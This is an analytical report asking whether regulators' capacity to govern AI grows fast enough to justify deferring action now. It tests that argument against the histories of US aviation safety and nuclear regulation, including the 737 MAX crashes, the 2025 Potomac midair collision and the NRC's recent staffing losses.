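# Does the capacity to govern AI grow over time, and does that justify doing less now?

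## What governance capacity is and what the argument for waiting assumes

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much to do now about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), partly because they disagree about how capable future regulators will be. Some expect regulators in ten years to know more and have stronger powers than today's, and conclude that much of the work can wait. Others think those regulators may be no better placed, because the technology will also have advanced and AI companies will be richer and harder to restrain. Deferral means acting less, or later, on a risk in the expectation that future institutions will deal with it.

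Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, describe a camp, strongest among Silicon Valley libertarians, that would wait to regulate until the problems AI causes are clearer. They argue that a government that holds back has still made a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. But they also take the worry about early rules seriously. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. An early AI rule could similarly target the wrong danger.

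Much therefore depends on how able the later regulators will be, which people on both sides tend to assume.

### The five parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is a public body's ability to understand a technology, make decisions about it and enforce them. It has five parts: legal authority, expert staff, money, information and independence. Legal authority covers the power to inspect, license, forbid and fine. Expert staff can tell a sound safety claim from a weak one. Money pays for the staff, and a steady budget buys more than an erratic one with the same average, since specialists take a long time to hire and often leave quickly. Information means knowledge of products, accidents and near misses, most of which starts out inside the companies. Independence is the freedom to decide against the industry and against politicians who want it to grow.

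States have written much the same list into law. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to separate it from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Members must also ensure that plant operators report significant safety incidents to the regulator in good time. Article 70 of the EU AI Act similarly requires national authorities to act independently. Member states must provide them with money, infrastructure and permanent staff who understand AI in depth, and must reassess those needs every year.

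Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, count finance, skilled staff and access to information among the prerequisites of regulation. They distinguish four abilities that a regulatory system needs: diagnosing trends, organising its own processes, monitoring and enforcing, and coordinating scattered bodies. They are sceptical about independence on paper, though political scientists often use statutes to measure independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* describes one such measure, by Fabrizio Gilardi, which looks for legal provisions that shield an agency from elected politicians. Lodge and Mennicken observe that regulators with similar statutory powers perform rather differently, and that a reputation for independence is more closely associated with a reputation for capacity than with the wording of the statute. This is plausible, because an agency that cannot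 check a company's figures has to rely on them, however independent it is by law.

Some parts of governance capacity can grow while others shrink. Suppose a country has an agency for delivery robots, with five software engineers. After a bad accident, parliament gives the agency power to take any model off the streets. It also doubles the agency's budget, funded by a yearly levy that the manufacturers negotiate with the ministry of trade. Within a year, three of the engineers leave for the manufacturers, who pay better. The agency now has more authority and money, but less independence and only two people who can read the robots' code. Whether its capacity has risen depends on the task. Its capacity to handle a recall that requires finding a software fault has probably fallen.

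Bank supervisors, for example, gained information under Basel II without the expertise to use it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts that this international framework for the capital that banks must hold required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but supervisors lacked the technical skill to judge whether the models worked. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds similar unevenness among governments preparing for the most capable AI systems. The countries it assesses have made the most progress on institutions and organisation, while incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border warnings lag.

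A single score can hide such changes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, grades an oversight body's independence together with its authority, and its resources together with its expertise. On such a scale, the robot agency's new powers could cancel out its new dependence on the manufacturers.

### Absolute capacity and the capacity gap

A regulator can grow every year and still fall behind. Say the robot agency starts with 10 million euros and 1,000 robots to oversee, or 10,000 euros a robot. Three years later its budget has doubled to 20 million. The number of robots has doubled every year and stands at 8,000. The agency now has 2,500 euros for each robot, and its budget relative to the activity has changed by a factor of

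2 ÷ 8 = 1/4.

If both trends last another three years, the budget will be four times its original size, but the ratio will have fallen to a sixteenth of its original value. Absolute capacity, at least in money, will have risen throughout. But the capacity gap, which is the difference between the capacity a regulator has and the capacity it needs to address the technology's current risks, will have widened.

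The ratio is only a rough guide, because risk depends on more than the number of robots. If all 8,000 run the same software, one good examination covers most of what matters, and the agency needs far less than eight times the money. It may need more than that if the newer robots are heavier and faster. The gap can also close without any growth in capacity if the products become safer. A claim that the gap is widening for AI therefore needs evidence of how much oversight the risks require as well as how much capacity regulators have, and there is no agreed measure of adequate AI oversight.

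Money is also the easiest of the five parts to count, but for AI the worse shortage may be in understanding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this gap keeps growing because AI systems advance while overseers' ability to follow them stays roughly the same. On this view, forcing companies to disclose more helps only as long as officials can understand what they receive. Regulators today rely on knowing enough to talk credibly with developers without building systems themselves, and the paper predicts that this kind of expertise will stop being enough as systems become more opaque. The history of the public AI testing institutes offers direct evidence on whether overseers' understanding really fails to improve.

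Development researchers use "capacity gap" in another sense, to mean a difference between countries. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) reviews that literature, including an index of governments' readiness for AI on which sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region. A country could close this kind of gap by catching up with its neighbours while all of them fell further behind the technology.

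### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law and the agencies that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts may take years more to settle what it means. Old rules then continue to apply to products their drafters never imagined, or new products come under no effective rules.

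David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a different difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its social effects to choose a direction. By the time they know enough, the economy and daily life have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution that would give it a reason to.

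*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog essay, treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem, but the difference between them matters for deferral. A legislature able to pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, yet in 1908 it still would not have known what to write, because passing laws faster does not reduce early ignorance about a technology.

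People who want to wait and people who want to act now can both cite the dilemma, since little is known early on and change becomes harder later. Of the five parts of capacity, a regulator tends to gain information and experienced staff over time. But new authority may become harder to win and independence harder to keep, because the industry has by then acquired customers, employees and lobbyists. Part of the reason, as Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone.

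Parson nevertheless rejects the bleakest reading of the dilemma, that control always comes too early or too late, and his evidence gives deferral some historical support. Industrial democracies did clean up their cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two, but their case becomes easier to win as the pollution grows and engineers show that remedies work at moderate cost. He finds that control has tended to succeed where the harm works through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust fumes, even if the product is new. It has also succeeded where competent organisations can build precaution into a limited number of facilities, as in nuclear power and aviation, and, with more doubt, where the danger comes from research that public funders can halt.

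He places AI outside these groups, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology, as a field so diffuse and loosely defined that a rule can easily cover too much or too little. He made this judgement before a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, came to dominate the field. With so few developers, a regulator has fewer places to inspect, which makes this part of AI look somewhat more like aviation. But what people do with the models afterwards remains as diffuse as he feared. He also counts controls that arrive late and then catch up as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

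Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, making technology less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment, rather than waiting or regulating everything at the start. For instance, a system with many small production units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, include these recommendations among the parts of his work that later writers neglect. Economists have a similar idea called option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known.

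### The four premises of deferral

Spelled out, the argument for deferral needs four premises:

1. Governance capacity will grow without special effort.
2. It will grow fast enough relative to the risk.
3. Governments will use it to reduce the risk.
4. Society can bear or reverse the harm done before then.

Governance capacity is less likely to grow without special effort than it might seem. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how American regulators dealt with gene therapies and with connected and automated vehicles, concluded that public agencies can expand their expertise while a technology is changing quickly. The agencies did so through deliberate strategies, some of which involved spending their own resources to build knowledge outside the agency. A defender of waiting can answer that future officials will do the same in the ordinary course of their work, without anyone arranging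 it today, but this assumes favourable conditions. Lodge and Mennicken think regulatory capacity is likely to develop only in fairly stable political and legal climates, and they list uncertain funding among the obstacles. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding that the US federal government is severely short of staff with AI expertise and that uncompetitive pay keeps agencies from recruiting and retaining them.

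What a government defers also matters. It can postpone substantive rules, which tell companies what they may or must do, while it hires experts and sets up channels for reporting incidents. If it postpones these steps too, it slows the growth in capacity it is counting on.

The premise about speed concerns the capacity gap. In the example of the robot agency with its doubled budget, capacity grows, but not fast enough. Dates matter more here than long-run averages, because a regulator that becomes excellent in 2040 can't prevent an accident in 2030.

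A capable regulator may still fail to act on the risk. One reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. An agency without its own experts is therefore easier to sway. Politicians may also change course. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser cite the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act before it had come fully into force, apparently under pressure from the Trump administration, and President Trump's executive order seeking to pre-empt state AI laws. A capable regulator can also use its powers badly by blocking useful products. An editorial in the magazine *risk&regulation* observes that some people associate well-equipped regulators with red tape and over-zealotry.

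The premise that society can bear or reverse early harm matters most when capacity grows slowly. Late regulation is harmful but tolerable if victims can recover and engineers can undo the damage. If the harm is sudden and permanent, a regulator that catches up later cannot help. Early rules can also be hard to reverse. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that legislatures can correct a mistaken rule once they know more, but concede that governing institutions favour stability and that rules tend to persist. Lock-in, where a rule, technology or industry has become too costly or too well defended to change, can therefore be a reason against acting early as well as against waiting.

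Eight cases test these premises one by one. Five come from older fields and were chosen because they followed different courses. Aviation safety in the United States shows growth. American nuclear regulation has been accused of overreach, and chemical regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act has been accused of stagnation. The supervision of derivatives and banks includes a reversal. In genetic engineering, scientists and governments acted early and later relaxed the rules. The other three cases concern AI itself: the American and British testing institutes, the EU AI Act, and a California bill that the governor vetoed. Because the set was picked for variety, it can show that each course is possible and under what conditions, but not how often each occurs.

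## Aviation safety in the United States

Of the eight cases, aviation is the most encouraging for those who favor waiting to govern AI. By October 2019, American airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators. The agencies that oversee flying took about fifty years to reach roughly their present form, and Congress often strengthened them only after a disaster.

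### How Congress built the agencies

The aviation industry asked for the first federal law. Its leaders believed that planes could not reach their commercial potential until the federal government improved safety standards, according to *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, published by the FAA, today's safety regulator. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, some 22 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for promoting aviation as well as for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

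The department started quickly, partly by borrowing staff. Three of the five units in its new Aeronautics Branch were in existing bureaus, including the airways unit in the Bureau of Lighthouses. The first rules appeared on 31 December 1926, seven months after the act. By February 1927 the department had also named 57 medical examiners. The FAA counts them as its first designees, people outside the agency who carry out checks on its behalf.

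The next major law, the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, had several causes. In 1934, President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a commission on commercial aviation after a scandal over the Army's poor training and equipment for flying the mail, according to ATC History's *FAA History*. Fly Ithaca (2025), a local airport's website, also cites a series of deadly crashes. The act moved regulation from the Commerce Department to an independent authority and gave that authority power over fares and routes. In 1940 Roosevelt split the authority in two and returned both parts to the department, although one of them, the Civil Aeronautics Board, still made its decisions independently of the secretary.

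On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people aboard died. The collision was a trigger event, an accident or scandal that leads a legislature to create or strengthen a regulator. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act in 1958, and the first head of the new Federal Aviation Agency took his oath on 1 November that year, 28 months after the collision (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*). The act let the agency write safety rules and gave it sole responsibility for a traffic control system that civil and military aircraft would share.

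But passenger planes had collided in midair before the Grand Canyon crash. The journalist Lesley Kennedy cites an FAA count of 32 midair collisions involving passenger planes between 1938 and 1960, of which 22 were fatal and killed 456 people. The response lag, the time from the first good evidence of a danger to a working public response, was 28 months if counted from June 1956, but considerably longer if counted from the earlier collisions.

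Separating accident investigation from regulation took longer still. After 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote safety rules and investigated crashes, so its investigators might have to fault the board's own rules. The 1958 act gave rulemaking to the new agency and left investigation with the board. In 1967 Congress gathered the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and moved investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB began with 185 staff from the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

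The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was then part of the same department as the FAA, whose conduct it often had to examine. Congress passed a law to end this arrangement in 1974, the same year it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NTSB became fully independent in April 1975, almost 49 years after the first federal aviation law.

Capacity sometimes fell sharply during this long period of growth. In August 1981 air traffic controllers went on an illegal strike, and the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The FAA imposed restrictions to keep flying safe, and it could not lift the last of them until the spring of 1984.

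### How the system learns from accidents

The law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aviation accidents, so neither the airline nor the FAA can choose to skip an investigation. The board has investigated more than 153,000 of these accidents since 1967, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. Investigators examine wreckage and flight recorders and interview those involved, and after major accidents the board may question witnesses at a public hearing. It then determines a probable cause and publishes its findings, so that other airlines, manufacturers and foreign regulators can check their own operations for the same fault.

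The board addresses numbered recommendations to particular bodies, most importantly the FAA, and tracks the response to each, but it cannot order anyone to fix the problems it finds. It has issued more than 15,500 recommendations across all forms of transport and closed more than 12,700. By August 2024, recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones. That rate is impressive for a body that cannot compel action, but it excludes recommendations that are still open and does not distinguish changes made within a month from those that took fifteen years.

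Crashes are too rare and destructive to be the only source of lessons, so pilots and controllers also report near misses. They will do so only if reporting does not endanger their careers. The FAA therefore promises controllers that they can raise concerns through its programme without fear of punishment, and NASA, which cannot take away a pilot's licence, runs a separate confidential system. Other systems use radar or onboard recorders to detect aircraft that flew too close together, so they do not depend on voluntary reports.

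The FAA then has to change something, such as a flight procedure, a training requirement or a design standard. It amends its design standards continually, and a new type of aircraft has to meet the latest version. A modified version of an older type is sometimes allowed to meet earlier standards instead, which later became important for the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How much safer flying became

By the FAA's count, midair collisions involving passenger planes killed about 20 people a year from 1938 to 1960. In the ten years before October 2019, accidents of every kind killed one passenger on American airlines. Far more people flew in the later period, so the risk per flight fell more than the number of deaths. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

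It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the improvement. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, wrote that the FAA's certification of aircraft had played a major role. But the FAA had commissioned the review, and some of its staff sat on the panel. Jet engines also fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines have reason to avoid crashes even without regulation, because crashes scare away customers.

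These causes also overlap, because federal agencies did much of the work that improved navigation. They ran the lighted airways, introduced radio beacons and combined radar with computers in traffic control. The airlines set up the first three traffic control centres with the government's encouragement, and the government took them over in 1936. Regulators in another field may not repeat aviation's record if companies there gain less from safety, or if the technology becomes more dangerous as it improves.

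### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work, which goes much further than the delegation to medical examiners that began in 1927. This saves public money and uses the knowledge of the engineers closest to the design. But the company whose aircraft those engineers check also decides their pay and promotion.

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA approved the first version in March 2017. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, Boeing did not inform the FAA of this change. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

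On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the planes keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the planes three days later.

The investigations found serious weaknesses in the FAA's expertise. The international review found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design, with "inadequate awareness" of MCAS (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019). The panel also found that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who held FAA authority. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel recommended reviewing the workforce in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

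Investigators disagreed about the underlying problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed regulatory capture for "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The international panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable, but suggested making the process less bureaucratic so that people would share important information about a design. The two accounts are compatible, because a shortage of specialists makes an agency easier to influence. But if capture was the main problem, hiring more engineers would solve only part of it.

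Because the MAX was a modified 737, some of the standards it had to meet dated from the original certification in 1967. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on modified aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would respond. This is a case of policy drift, in which an unchanged rule loses its effect as circumstances change. It also shows how a capacity gap can open inside a mature agency. The FAA had decades of experience certifying aircraft, but aircraft software had become too complex for its specialists and procedures.

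The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, signalled in September 2020 that legislation would follow, as Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds ‘disturbing pattern’ of Boeing failures* (2020) reported. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December, about 26 months after the first crash. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf.

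### The 2025 collision near Washington

The 2020 law dealt with aircraft design, but the next major failure came in air traffic control, which the FAA both operates and regulates. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying along the Potomac River struck a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to General Aviation News' *NTSB* (2026).

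The helicopter was on a published route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that followed the eastern shoreline at the maximum permitted altitude could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the planes and stay clear of them. This helicopter was flying too high, and neither crew saw the other in time.

The FAA already had evidence of the danger. Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the final report's analysis, which lists several sets of data from the area around the airport:

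| Source of data | Period | Close encounters recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes |
| Automated risk detection | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Collision-avoidance alarms in cockpits | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
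| Radar tracks of helicopters on two routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month within 500 feet of a plane |

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that the radar data also showed that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

These numbers look more alarming in hindsight than they may have at the time. Nearly all the encounters ended safely, the FAA had no standard definition of when aircraft were too close, and nobody had analysed some of the radar data for this purpose before the crash. But these facts do not excuse the agency's reviewers, who examined automated risk reports mainly for breaches of the rules. The system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision.

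Controllers at the airport had identified the danger without any of this analysis. After a near collision at almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Higher management did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The FAA could not produce records of the annual route reviews its own orders required. After the crash, the FAA took 44 days to remove the dangerous section from its charts.

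The FAA had also resisted outside advice. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB urged the FAA to require some tour operators to install receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. The proposal would not have required a receiver in the jet that crashed two months later. But in an NTSB simulation of that flight, a similar system warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the equipment on board. An FAA official later told the NTSB that the agency supported a much broader requirement.

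Shortly before the collision, one controller was handling both planes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies. The control tower was below its staffing target, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty to split the work and that the supervisor had chosen not to, so a shortage of staff does not explain the collision. The NTSB did conclude that heavy traffic had regularly strained the tower's workforce. Morale had been low since the FAA downgraded the tower in 2018, and some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

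The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. In one, the NTSB asked the FAA to include workload and the local cost of living when it grades control towers. The FAA had already announced in December 2025 that it would replace its separate safety management systems with a single agency-wide one. Its success will depend partly on whether managers act on what controllers tell them.

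### Aviation and the four premises of deferral

Aviation most strongly supports the premise that society can bear the harm done while regulators improve. A plane crash kills a limited number of people and usually leaves evidence of its cause, which engineers can use to make later flights safer. The FAA can also ground every plane of one type in the country with a single order. Crashes in the early decades were frequent enough to give investigators plenty to study. Regulators have much less chance to learn this way where accidents are very rare, or where the first serious one could do irreversible harm.

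The record gives less support to the premise that capacity grows without special effort. Capacity grew over several decades, but through a series of laws, and in 1958 and 2020 Congress acted only after many people had died. The industry also helped at the start by asking for regulation, which later regulators cannot count on. The agencies improved fast enough for flying to become very safe in the long run, but not fast enough to prevent the collisions before 1958 or the two 737 MAX crashes.

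Future governments may also fail to use the capacity they have. By 2025 the FAA had nearly seventy years of experience, clear authority over helicopter routes, and far better data than any earlier regulator. Yet it left the Potomac route in place for more than eleven years after the 2013 near miss. Someone who argued in 1958 for leaving midair collisions to a more capable future agency would have been right about how capable it would become, but probably would not have expected that.

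## Nuclear power regulation in the United States

Congress gave nuclear power an independent regulator about twenty years after it allowed a commercial industry. Making air accident investigation independent took more than twice as long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, later grew to about 4,000 staff. The aviation case doesn't show whether a stronger regulator also makes better decisions, and people disagree sharply about whether the NRC does. Some critics say it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the country burned coal instead, while others say it gives way to the industry. The NRC has lost about a sixth of its workforce since 2024.

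### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had created in 1946, both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth.

The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan showed how these aims could conflict. The AEC's own panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised concerns about the plant. The AEC withheld the panel's report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while his agency was still reviewing the licence application, and the AEC eventually issued a "conditional" construction permit. This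 account comes from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that wants more advanced reactors built and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the story. The AEC had expertise and information from its advisers but lacked the independence to act on them.

The AEC first tried to solve the problem internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963. Ten years later it asked Congress for a full legal separation. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. A second new agency took over research and promotion. Years of criticism, rather than a single disaster, led Congress to act, so reform doesn't always need a trigger event.

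### Three Mile Island

The new agency's independence did not make it a good regulator straight away. On 28 March 1979, a series of mechanical failures and mistakes in the emergency response caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It remains the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, though it had only very minor effects on health nearby.

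The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed attitudes as well as equipment, and called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and, "above all", attitudes. It wanted a new regulatory agency to set strict standards, but warned that a plant could meet every government requirement and still be unsafe. It therefore recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. After the accident, the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

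The NRC survived, kept its five-member commission and gained a separate enforcement office, among other reforms. It typically stations two inspectors permanently at each plant, and others visit during the year to check that valves close, pumps work and the plant could withstand an earthquake or a severe storm. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that these inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. If so, the industry's own checks usefully supplement public inspection but would be a poor replacement for it.

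Twenty years after the accident, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) still thought the NRC was too weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) concluded, after a two-year investigation, that the NRC had let serious safety problems go unfixed for years in deference to the industry. POGO based part of its case on the NRC's own data about how long high-priority issues stayed open. Its conclusion does not refute the charge of overregulation, because an agency can be slow to fix known hazards in old plants while demanding too much of new ones.

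### The overregulation objection

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order stating that the NRC had "failed to license new reactors" even as technology was expected to make them safer and cheaper, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission has IT recs to address amid Trump ‘reform’ of the agency*. The order also criticized the NRC's use of safety models that assume no dose of radiation is completely safe. Under these models, every reduction in exposure counts as a benefit, so a regulator who does not weigh the cost never has a reason to stop tightening the rules.

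In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney objects to the lessons that officials drew from Three Mile Island. He argues that investigators assumed even an accident with no detectable radiation harm to the public was intolerable. If heavy spending to prevent such accidents leads a society to burn more coal, the resulting air pollution may do more harm than the accidents would have.

Whether it does depends on what would have happened under looser rules. Suppose a stricter rule prevents an average of 0.1 deaths a year from accidents at a planned reactor. It also raises by 5 percentage points the chance that the company cancels the reactor and runs a coal plant, whose smoke kills 20 people a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how the objection works. The rule adds

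0.05 × 20 = 1

expected death a year from coal, ten times as many as it prevents. But if the company would have cancelled the reactor anyway, because demand for electricity had fallen or the banks would not lend, the rule causes none of those deaths.

The last big attempt to build reactors fits both readings. In 2007 the NRC was preparing for at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the recent reforms. The NRC hired heavily, yet it took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and most of the other applications produced no reactors. Slow licensing may have discouraged companies. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed the NRC's later staff cuts to the industry not growing as expected, and an industry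 can fail to grow for reasons unrelated to its regulator.

It is also hard to tell how much regulation added to construction costs. A rule that changes while a reactor is half built can force expensive rework. But inexperienced builders, poor management and high interest rates also make reactors expensive, and each month of delay adds interest whatever caused it. A fair estimate of regulation's share would have to compare reactors that were alike except in how much their rules changed, and the United States has built few reactors that similar.

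Strict regulation may also have helped the industry. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC and concludes that public confidence, an independent regulator and consistent rules have been essential to sustained nuclear growth. On this view, a good safety record helps utilities build plants, because people who distrust the regulator will oppose a plant near their homes. The paper still supports lower licensing fees and simpler environmental reviews.

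The objection is strongest as a criticism of the job Congress gave the NRC in 1974. Congress ended the AEC's conflict of interest by creating a commission concerned only with the safety of civilian nuclear activities, so deaths from a coal plant that ran in place of a reactor were outside its responsibilities. More engineers and a bigger budget would have helped the NRC estimate the risks of a reactor, but would not have made it responsible for the risks of not building one. An AI regulator charged only with preventing disasters could likewise overlook the risks of not building AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, and found that this history can supply such cautionary lessons even though the technologies differ greatly.

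### The push for faster licensing

Congress had begun to change the NRC's priorities before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the agency to license and oversee reactors more efficiently, which would also lower the fees companies pay, and to revise its mission statement. The act also let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses.

Trump's Executive Order 14300 went much further. It told the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. If the NRC misses a deadline, it can recover less of its cost from the applicant, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which gives the NRC less autonomy than it had before.

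Several of the new rules date from late 2026. On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. Supporters told the NRC that the traditional process was slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified data and different attitudes to risk would weaken civilian oversight. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that safety standards would not change. But at a Senate hearing in May, NRC chairman Ho Nieh had not directly answered questions about how the agency would check the quality of such data.

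Another rule sets deadlines for hearings in which members of the public or other parties contest a licence. The most complex cases must finish within 18 months and the simplest within six, whereas earlier hearings often took years (The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). Hearings will start before the NRC's staff have completed their technical review, so challengers may have to make their case without the review's conclusions. The NRC dropped some of its harsher proposals after public comment, including limits on who may represent the parties. The rule covers proceedings announced on or after 3 December, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

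In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) noted. The AEC had kept this committee's warnings about Fermi 1 from the governor.

### Fewer staff and quicker decisions

The NRC had been shrinking for more than a decade when the latest departures began.

| Date | NRC staff |
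|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | About 4,000 |
| By 2017 | About 3,400 |
| July 2024 | 2,957 |
| June 2026 | 2,477 |

The first two figures come from FEDweek, which cites the GAO, and the others come from Freedom Bunker, which cites the GAO's latest report. The early decline did not necessarily widen the capacity gap, because the NRC had hired staff to handle applications that never came. The recent decline is more worrying because the NRC now expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

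GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, attributed most of the NRC's net loss of about 500 staff after July 2024 to voluntary retirements. The NRC dismissed only four people, although Nilsen links the wave of early retirements to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. A federal hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing people who left. At the end of 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) reported that the agency's attrition was no higher than the federal rate of 7 to 9%, but it reached 12.4% in fiscal year 2025.

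Companies are also hiring away the NRC's specialists. Nieh said in June that they paid far more than the government, and half of the outside parties the GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff. Congress anticipated this problem and gave the NRC special powers in the ADVANCE Act, but by July 2026 the NRC had used them only to give 18 people bonuses totaling $335,000. Officials told the GAO that they first needed to finish a workforce planning tool, which they had delayed several times. They also worried that raises for a few specialists would force them to raise pay across whole job categories and therefore charge applicants more.

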